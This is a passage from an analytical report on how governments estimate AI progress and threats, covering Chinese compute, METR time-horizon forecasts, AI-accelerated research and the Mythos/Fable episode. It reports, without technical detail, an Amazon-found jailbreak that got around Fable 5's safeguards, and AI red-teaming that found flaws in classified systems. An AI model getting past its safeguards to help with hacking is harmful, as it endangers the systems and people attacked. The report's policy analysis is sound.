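In a government speech cited by a reader of Zakaria's article, a Chinese official gave a third figure, putting China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second). If that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, reasonably close to Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside China. If it counts 8-bit operations, it equals only 800,000.

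### Adding the four parts

The table combines Epoch AI's figures for diverted chips with Zakaria's figures for the other three parts. All figures are in H100-equivalents, as of about the end of 2025.

| Part | Low | Central | High | Gap between low and high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported legally | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 | 175,000 |
| Made in China | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1.1 million | 540,000 |
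| Diverted | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million | 1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | 600,000 | 1.03 million | 1.8 million | 1.2 million |
| Total | 1.8 million | 3.1 million | 5.1 million | 3.2 million |

The leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and China's total is between 9% and 25% of that. Either end of that range is unlikely, because all four estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation narrows China's total to 2.4–4.3 million H100-equivalents. Some chips may be counted twice, because a smuggler's cloud company can rent chips to Chinese customers before shipping them to China.

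The total has grown since then. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 would add 880,000, almost doubling the domestic part. Smuggling also appears to have continued on a large scale, based on the SemiAnalysis figure.

Diverted and rented chips account for almost four-fifths of the gap between the low and high totals. In the table, diverted chips contribute slightly more, but the upper limit for rented chips is much less certain because it depends on Zakaria's assumption about how many deals remain undiscovered. Using King's maximum of 9 million instead raises the high total to 12.3 million, and rented chips then account for about 80% of the gap. In that case, even a perfect count of smuggled chips would leave the total uncertain by several million.

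## How well can the pace of AI progress be forecast?

Test scores and chip counts measure AI as it is now. To predict how good models will be in a year or two, forecasters can extend a measured trend, pool many people's probability estimates, or write scenarios and list the events that would show which one is coming true.

### Extending a trend line

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that introduced a measure called the *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

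METR gets this number by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the model's horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 4 hours and β = 1, a model should complete 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and a third of eight-hour tasks.

METR then plots the horizons of successive frontier models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms:

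log₂ h = a + m/T

where m is the number of months since the first release, a is the starting level and T is the doubling time. For models released between 2019 and 2025, T came to about seven months. The line fits closely, with an R² of 0.98 according to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which means that release dates account for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

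AI progress is about as fast when measured by a stricter standard of success. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every 212 days at a 50% success rate and every 213 days at 80%. But models take about 14 months to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80% of the time.

Estimates of the doubling time have fallen below seven months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the update shows the best models finishing tasks that take a person about a working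 week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

The table starts from a 40-hour week and extends three of these doubling times for two years, counting 167 working hours to the month.

| Doubling time | Source | Growth in two years | Task length after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR, for 2019 to 2025 | 11 times | 430 hours (2.6 months of work) |
| 135 days | Greenblatt, for 2025 | 42 times | 1,700 hours (10 months of work) |
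| 3.6 months | Faisal, for late 2026 | 102 times | 4,100 hours (two years of work) |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than nine. An official planning for late 2028 would have to prepare for software that can do either a few months or two years of a programmer's work unaided.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans about 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test had few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long people would need for them instead of timing anyone.

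### The case against trend lines

Critics of METR's trend line doubt that it measures anything that grows steadily. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same increase in temperature. Without such a scale, exponential growth in the chosen measure may not mean exponential growth in the underlying ability.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and estimated how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI developers than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain. Some of the growth in time horizons across the two-to-30-minute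 range may reflect the scale rather than improvement in the models.

A close fit to past data also doesn't rule out a slowdown. The first half of an S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential, so one would expect an R² of 0.98 in either case until the curve starts to bend.

The most practical objection is that test tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is easier for developers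 to reward a model for code that passes a test than for choosing a good research question.

Defenders of the trend line can point to its record. When Cotra made her forecasts for 2026 in January, the long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because progress seemed to be speeding up, and gave a 20% chance that the figure would exceed 40. By November it was about 40, though METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime. The extrapolation was too low by a factor of about two, and people who expected a slowdown were further off. Forecasts can also be too high. Early in 2025, Greenblatt had seen good arguments for very fast progress, such as an eight-hour horizon by that August, but models fell well short of that.

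Naam's figures cast more doubt on the trend's level than on its slope. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the recent pace, so if the factor were constant, AI's performance on real work would follow the same curve 18 months later. Naam reports that the gap widened between June and October, which would mean that AI is also improving more slowly on real work, but four months of data from one company is weak evidence. For now, the trend is a fair guide to the next year of progress on tasks that a computer can check, but a poor guide to how much office or laboratory work AI can take over.

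### IARPA's forecasting tournament

Pooled judgement has a longer history inside the intelligence community. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency within ODNI, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams recruited volunteers to put probabilities on hundreds of questions about world affairs, such as whether a country would leave the euro by a given date.

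IARPA used the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. IARPA had asked teams to beat the simple average of a control group by 20% in the first year. Tetlock's team beat it by about 60% and did better still in the second, after which IARPA stopped funding the other teams. Short training in probability helped, as did letting people work in groups and giving more weight to those with good records. The team also pushed the pooled probability away from 50%, using a formula such as

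p_new = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. The adjustment makes sense when each person knows only part of the evidence, because someone who knew all of it would be more certain than any of them.

The project called its top 2% of forecasters *superforecasters*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research that found they stayed accurate for several years, so their success was not just luck.

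Superforecasters' often-cited advantage of about 30% over intelligence analysts with access to secrets may partly reflect how the forecasts were combined rather than forecasting skill. The figure comes from a comparison with a classified prediction market in which analysts traded forecasts, and the two sides used different methods to combine their forecasts.

The tournament's successors had less influence, and none became a routine part of writing national estimates. SciCast, an IARPA-funded prediction market on science and technology, closed in 2015. In 2017 IARPA started a competition that paired human forecasters with software, and it later offered prizes for geopolitical forecasting, but neither became a permanent service. The agencies closed their classified prediction market in 2020. INFER, a public platform for forecasting policy questions, started at universities and moved to RAND.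 Tetlock's project became a company that sells forecasts.

The tournament's questions also differed from the ones officials ask about AI. Most tournament questions resolved within a year, and for most the safe guess was that things would stay as they were.

### The record on AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, held a tournament on long-term risks. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that 169 superforecasters and experts took part over four months. Participants forecast when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%.

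Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible. One bad miss doesn't prove poor calibration, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. But this was not an isolated case, since the institute called the olympiad result "even more surprising" when it reviewed the tournament's questions on AI. The experts did somewhat better than the superforecasters, perhaps because the habit of betting on the status quo works less well for AI than for governments and borders.

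The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), panellists forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, which the median respondent gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of such AI by 2050 is about 40% (half of 80%), and it passes 50% in the late 2050s. With the assumption, they gave a 25% chance of such AI before 2039.

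The panel's short-term forecasts were easier to check, and at least on METR's 80% time horizon, extrapolating the trend did better. In April, when that horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The experts also expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters by 2028. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings from the Mythos result, so even the old trend of doubling every seven months would reach it in early 2027.

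Long-term forecasts depend heavily on wording. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted the year before. Even careful definitions do not always prevent misunderstanding. When METR and the institute asked people to forecast the effects of a threefold acceleration in AI progress, some participants seemed to have understood the phrase differently, as METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) acknowledges.

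Forecasts from surveys, markets and models have all shifted to earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues see this as a stronger signal because the methods are independent, but they are less independent than they look, since everyone involved reads the same news about the same AI systems. A long run of revisions in one direction also suggests that forecasters are adjusting too slowly, because anyone who expects to move their estimate earlier next year should move it now.

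### Scenarios and signposts

The writer of a scenario picks some assumptions, such as a doubling time that shrinks as AI takes over more research, and works out what would follow and when. This doesn't require agreement on how likely the scenario is. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story published in 2025, in which AI speeds up its own development until it exceeds human ability. Readers can compare a scenario's dates and thresholds with events.

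So far, *AI 2027* has had mixed results when compared with actual progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the speed-up METR found at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario implies AI can handle tasks 111 times longer than those OpenAI's staff can actually give it. They could both be right, because Mowshowitz's comparison is about how fast models improve on tests, while Naam's is about what they can do at work.

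Sarma and colleagues recommend treating every forecast as material for scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, and officials could prepare for fast AI progress in the same way. Each plan would include *signposts*, observable events that should prompt officials to reconsider. Their examples include an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own and AI doing more than half of AI research.

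Extending METR's trend gives a rough date for the first signpost. A two-week project is 80 hours, one doubling beyond the level of November 2026. AI would reach it in March 2027 at the recent pace and in June at the old one. If the signpost means real projects instead of test tasks, Naam's figures suggest it is much further away. Officials therefore need to agree on which measure counts before the date arrives, or they will argue about it afterwards. The second signpost is harder for outsiders to judge because they cannot see inside the laboratories.

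The RAND paper also calls for forecasts of what would happen under different policies. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about what to do. It would be more useful to know how good China's best model is likely to be in 2028 with and without foreign chips.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that the pace of AI progress can change. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from 12 August to 29 October the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on tests, compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between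 March 2024 and October 2025.

The published estimate of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) is based on Anthropic's capability index. METR calculated it by dividing the yearly gain since October 2025 by the yearly gain before then. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

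METR's time horizons offer a rough check. If their doubling time falls from 185 or 135 days to 3.6 months (about 110 days), progress is about 1.7 or 1.2 times as fast. METR's data cover models from all companies, and this range fits the figure of 1.4 better than the figure of 1.9. All these figures would be consistent with an industry-wide acceleration of around 1.4 times and a larger one at Anthropic.

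*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration in AI progress. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* had already found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as older types of model on three measures, but it found no acceleration on a fourth.

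Cotra estimates that if AI caused most of the speed-up, it has made researchers' labour about ten times more productive. She reasons that capability grows through compute and better algorithms, so if compute growth is unchanged and capability grows twice as fast, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times more productive. She raises this to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

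The result depends heavily on weighting labour and experiments equally. If labour counted for 70% and experiments for 30%, a 2.5-fold improvement in algorithms would need 3.7 times the labour instead of 6.3 times. The calculation matters for forecasting because a speed-up caused by AI could grow as AI improves, whereas one caused by a single good idea would fade.

### What the redactions mean for governments

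Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". An American official who reads the published version learns METR's conclusion but cannot check it. She cannot tell whether the removed evidence would move her estimate towards 1.1 or 2.9, or how METR ruled out other causes. Even full access would not have settled the estimate, because METR reported that its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

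Anthropic's August risk report shows how much an outsider can miss. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public wording was defensible, but a government that relied on it would have been less worried than the company's own figures warranted.

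The American government could ask Anthropic for the full text, or Congress could subpoena it, as Mowshowitz suggests, while an agency watching a Chinese laboratory has no such report to request. The agency also can't assume that Anthropic's figure applies to China. The stated reason for the redactions implies that Anthropic knows things its competitors don't, and the lower figure for all developers suggests that some have sped up less.

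Such an agency would have to infer the pace from public releases, which arrive late. Ho and colleagues' method took two to three months to detect a doubling of the pace, and Anthropic's best public model was two to three months behind its best private one. If a Chinese company's releases lagged by a similar amount, the agency would notice a doubling four to six months after it began. After six months, the company would have made as much progress as it previously made in a year.

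The early evidence would also be ambiguous. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace never changed. Suppose a Chinese laboratory had been gaining 14 index points a year. If it made a one-off jump of 7 points and then returned to its old pace, it would gain 14 points in six months. It would gain the same amount if its pace doubled with no jump. After 18 months, it would have gained 28 points in the first case and 42 in the second, a difference of a year's progress at the old pace.

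## How does uncertainty about AI affect judgements of military and cyber threats?

To tell officials how dangerous a foreign AI model is, analysts have to judge not only how good it is but also whether a foreign military has adopted it, whether that military has built a tool that works outside a laboratory, and whether the tool would change the outcome of a war or countries' access to each other's secrets. An error in the estimate of the model's capability affects the later judgements, and can grow or shrink at each step.

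### From a model to a threat

Suppose an agency wants to estimate how many of 100 government networks a foreign military could break into with its best AI model. The agency multiplies four quantities, but knows each only as a range. The figures here are invented.

| Step | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks in which the model can find a serious flaw | 40 | 80 | 2 |
| Chance that the military has adopted the model | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
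| Share of flaws it can turn into working attacks | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Share of attacks that get past the defenders | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| Expected number of networks breached | 0.4 | 22 | 54 |

No single range is wider than fivefold, but the high estimate is 54 times the low one. Both extremes are unlikely, and if the four errors are independent, the plausible range is about ninefold. Knowing the model perfectly would narrow that only to about eightfold, while knowing exactly how many flaws become working attacks would narrow it to about fourfold. Test scores mostly help with the first row, which is already one of the more certain ones.

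Uncertainty about AI causes smaller errors in a threat assessment when the threat depends little on how advanced the AI is. If a network has an old flaw that a two-year-old model could find, the risk is nearly the same whether a foreign model trails the frontier by four months or eight.

An agency can also estimate the cyber threat without knowing anything about Chinese laboratories, by attacking its own networks with the best American model and counting the breaches. The count is a rough upper limit on what a weaker foreign model could do to the same networks, provided that the foreign operators are no more skilled and have no help from an insider.

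### Does a lead of a few months matter to armed forces?

A common argument is that a lead of a few months hardly matters, because armed forces take years to absorb any new technology. Let L be the American lead in months, and let A(US) and A(China) be the months each military takes to put a new model into service. Then

lead in the field = L + A(China) − A(US)

When both militaries are equally slow to adopt AI, the delay postpones the effect of a lead without reducing it. If the United States is six months ahead and both sides take three years to put new models into use, its deployed models will still be six months ahead. At the recent pace, with task lengths doubling every 3.6 months, models that are six months ahead can finish tasks about three times as long.

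The argument is stronger when the two sides adopt technology at different speeds. The CIA's old purchasing process often took three years or more. If the American military took 36 months to adopt a new AI system and the Chinese military took 24, China would have the technology in use six months earlier, even if its laboratories were six months behind. It would still be first if the estimate of the American lead were wrong by three months in either direction. In that situation, an analyst would learn more by studying how the Chinese military buys and installs software than by refining the estimate of the lead.

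The time a military takes to adopt a new model can also change. Much of the delay comes from security approval, connecting the software to military data and training the people who will use it. A military that has done this once may be able to replace the model inside the system much faster. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that in April Gen. Reid Novotny, the chief AI officer at US Cyber Command, listed "going after companies that are model agnostic", meaning suppliers whose software works with any developer's model, among the things the command could do right away. If armed forces buy mostly from such suppliers, they could field a new model in weeks, and whoever had the better model that month would benefit.

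### Why cyber operations may be the exception

A model that can hack is close to a finished weapon, because it needs no factory or vehicle and its operators can reach many targets from their desks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Three weeks later, the National Security Agency (NSA) was one of the few agencies with access.

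Hacking ability can also jump within months. Anthropic's previous public model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 *zero-days* (flaws unknown to the software's makers). Anthropic's Logan Graham said Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Both figures come from Anthropic and may not cover the same software, but they suggest at least a twentyfold increase between models released two months apart.

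Defenders can use the same ability to find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable model. Their margin of safety is

margin = months until attackers catch up − months needed to fix the flaws

If attackers are six months behind defenders and repairs take four months, defenders finish with two months to spare. If the gap is really three months, attackers have a month to exploit the remaining flaws. A three-month error would matter little to a ten-year tank programme, but here it determines whether defenders finish in time. Such short gaps are realistic, since CAISI found in July that GLM-5.2 was four months behind American models in hacking. These short gaps also help explain why the Five Eyes leaders spoke of months rather than years.

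An attacker may need only one unnoticed way in to steal files or extort money. Shutting down an air-defence network at the start of a war also requires understanding that particular network, staying hidden in it for months and acting at the same moment as the troops. A better AI model helps with some of this, but human planning still takes time.

### What did the NSA learn about Mythos?

Anthropic shared its Mythos Preview model through Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations look for flaws in their own software before attackers found them. The NSA was one of about 40 organisations with access and used it to scan its own systems, according to eWeek's *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic’s Mythos AI Despite ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Designation*. The Department of Defense, which oversees the NSA, had by then labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in a dispute over surveillance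 and autonomous weapons.

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the results public on 11 June, when he told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He said he had heard this from the head of the NSA, Gen. Joshua Rudd. Warner was arguing that the government should be required to test frontier models before release.

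Officials soon gave a milder account. An unnamed official told the Associated Press on 23 June that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems. The model found certain flaws within hours, but that did not mean it could exploit them in that time, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The Economist's defence editor wrote that an official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The official described the work as *red-teaming*, in which authorised testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

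These accounts agree that Mythos took part in an authorised test, and none describes a break-in by outsiders. They disagree on whether the model got into the systems or only found flaws in them. It is also unclear how many systems it affected and how realistic the conditions were. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* describes highly specific simulated conditions. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) says the agencies ran Mythos against their own classified environments. The two corrections may come from the same official, so they may not be independent evidence.

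In the invented example, finding a flaw belongs in the first row and breaking in belongs in the last. Warner's version therefore implies a much greater threat than the official's, even though both describe the same test. The testers had permission, whereas a foreign attacker would first have to reach networks that mostly have no connection to the public internet. The official's version is more likely to be right, because the official was correcting the record with specific details. But officials have reason to play down weaknesses in classified networks, and nobody has published the test results.

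### The June export controls

On 9 June, two days before Warner spoke, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model: Mythos 5, which went to a few trusted organisations, and Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards and was available to anyone. According to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times, and officials had not objected.

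Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary. The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's side says the call included no details of the threat, but an official told Axios that the two sides had already talked for hours.

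The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the two models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

This was the first time the government had used export controls to cut off access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Rozenshtein thinks Commerce probably relied on its power to impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company a letter. BIS had already used this power to block chip sales to China. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States legally counts as an export to that person's home country. It is much less clear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the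 weights never leave the company's servers.

The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company also promised closer cooperation, including early access for government testers, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

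### Was the jailbreak a serious threat?

David Sacks, who advises the White House on technology, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read code and fix its faults, and had exposed only minor flaws.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company later ran other models on the same material, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the order blocked foreigners' access to an ability that Moonshot, a Chinese company, already offered.

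Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was disproportionate. More than 100 security experts wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The government published no detailed evidence for its view, and on the public record, the Amazon finding did not justify withdrawing the models.

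Officials may have had other reasons for the ban. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 approved ones, and the administration suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. That concern was about who had access to Mythos, so showing that Amazon's jailbreak was minor would not resolve it. But the concern doesn't explain a ban on every foreign user of Fable.

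### Judging models built at home

The government had far better access to Anthropic's models than it has to any secret Chinese model. It had used Mythos for weeks and helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. About six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware. Even so, officials raised no objection to Fable before its release, then treated it as a national security threat three days later. They allowed it back within three weeks with the same underlying model.

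The main disagreement was about how much Fable added to what attackers could already do. Measuring that requires giving the same task to other models. Anthropic said on the day of the order that publicly available models could find the same flaws, so a first comparison evidently took only hours. CAISI could have done one before Commerce sent the letter, but nothing public shows whether it did.

Knowledge was also spread across the government. The NSA knew what Mythos could do to a network, CAISI tested safeguards, the Treasury Secretary heard from Amazon, and the Commerce Department wrote the order. As one result, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, although they may have kept access to earlier versions. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA has since taken a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme and wants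 access to all AI models.

Analysts can therefore have good access to a model and still misjudge the threat it poses. If a Chinese model is published, they can make the same comparison that settled much of the argument over Fable. They can't do this for a private model, and they would also know far less about it.

### How worst cases add up

Analysts can exaggerate a threat even when each of their assumptions is reasonable. Suppose a cautious analyst uses a 1-in-10 worst case for each of the four steps from model to breach. If the four uncertainties are independent and about equally large, the chance of a result that bad is only about 1 in 200. An official who reads that every assumption was a 1-in-10 case may think the conclusion is also a 1-in-10 case. Air Force estimates during the missile gap were too high partly because, where evidence was missing, analysts assumed the Soviet Union had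 built what it could have built.

Repetition can have a similar effect. If Warner misunderstood Rudd, as the official said, then he described a test that found flaws as a break-in to almost all classified systems. Social media users then turned his remark into a claim that Mythos had "hacked the NSA". Tom's Hardware dated the test to 11 June, the day before the export order, and suggested that the test explained the order. But Warner described the test at a hearing that began at 10 a.m. on 11 June, so it almost certainly took place earlier.

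Analysts also have personal reasons to lean towards the worst case. An analyst who misses an attack may face a public inquiry, but few people remember a warning about an attack that never came.

It can be sensible to act on an unlikely threat. If a false alarm costs F and a missed threat costs M, an official should act when the probability is above

F / (F + M)

If missing a threat would do nine times as much harm as responding to a false alarm, an official should act when the probability of the threat exceeds 10%. This threshold already accounts for the greater harm of missing a threat, so an analyst who raises her estimate to be safe counts that harm twice. If she believes the probability is 4% but reports 12%, the official will act when he would not have done so on her honest estimate.

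### How warnings get missed

Analysts can also underestimate a threat, often because they demand too much proof. An analyst who waits for direct evidence that a foreign military has used an AI model in an attack will warn of the threat only after the attack. Readers can miss the threat too if they mistake an analyst's low confidence for low probability and ignore the report.

The performance of earlier models can also mislead analysts. Someone who had judged AI hacking by Opus 4.6 would have been badly unprepared for Mythos Preview two months later. Analysts who have issued several false alarms may hesitate to issue another warning, particularly when their leaders have said publicly that America is well ahead.

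The government learned of the Fable jailbreak because an investor's chief executive happened to be on the phone about another matter. If the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos's full hacking ability, hundreds of millions of people would have had access to that ability for three days, and the government's own testing would have missed the jailbreak. Officials may therefore have exaggerated this threat and also run a real risk of missing a more serious one.

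### Pressure to support a policy already chosen

Intelligence officers call it *politicisation* when analysts, or the officials above them, shape a judgement to suit a policy. This pressure can lead them to overstate a threat or understate it, and in 2026 the White House's position changed within weeks. President Trump first delayed an order that would have created a voluntary reporting system for advanced models, saying he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. The order he signed on 2 June ruled out mandatory licensing. The controls on Anthropic followed ten days later. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that critics called them licensing under another name. An analyst who wanted to please the White House would have played down the danger of frontier models in May and stressed it in mid-June.

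The administration was also angry with Anthropic. "They screwed us," one official said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth said events were proving the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. This anger would have made it harder for a government analyst to write that week that the jailbreak was minor.

An agency that recommends a policy can put pressure on its own analysts. If the NSA did call for emergency controls, its analysts would have found it awkward to report later that the threat was smaller than their leaders had said. Secrecy makes such pressure harder to detect. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, officials reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, though some of its assessments appeared later that summer.

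None of this proves that anyone changed an assessment. The government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar hacking ability, which looks like unequal treatment, but an official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. Testers could check this claim by running Mythos and its rivals on the same tasks. Investigators would need dated drafts of the assessments to find out whether politics affected the intelligence itself, because the drafts would show whether the analysts' judgement changed before or after the policy did.

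## How have uncertain estimates shaped decisions on chip exports?

To decide whether China may buy a chip, American officials have to judge what Chinese companies could do with it and how soon they could replace it with their own. They have made several major decisions on AI chips since 2022. Some of their judgements were wrong, and a trade deal or a scandal seems to have influenced other decisions more than any estimate did.

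### The limits of October 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It defined them partly by a score:

performance score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training large models, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 4,992 (312 × 16), just above the limit of 4,800 that BIS set. The rule applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at a rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second, and the A100's rate was exactly 600. These thresholds match the A100 so closely that BIS evidently based them on that chip rather than on an estimate of how much computing power would be dangerous.

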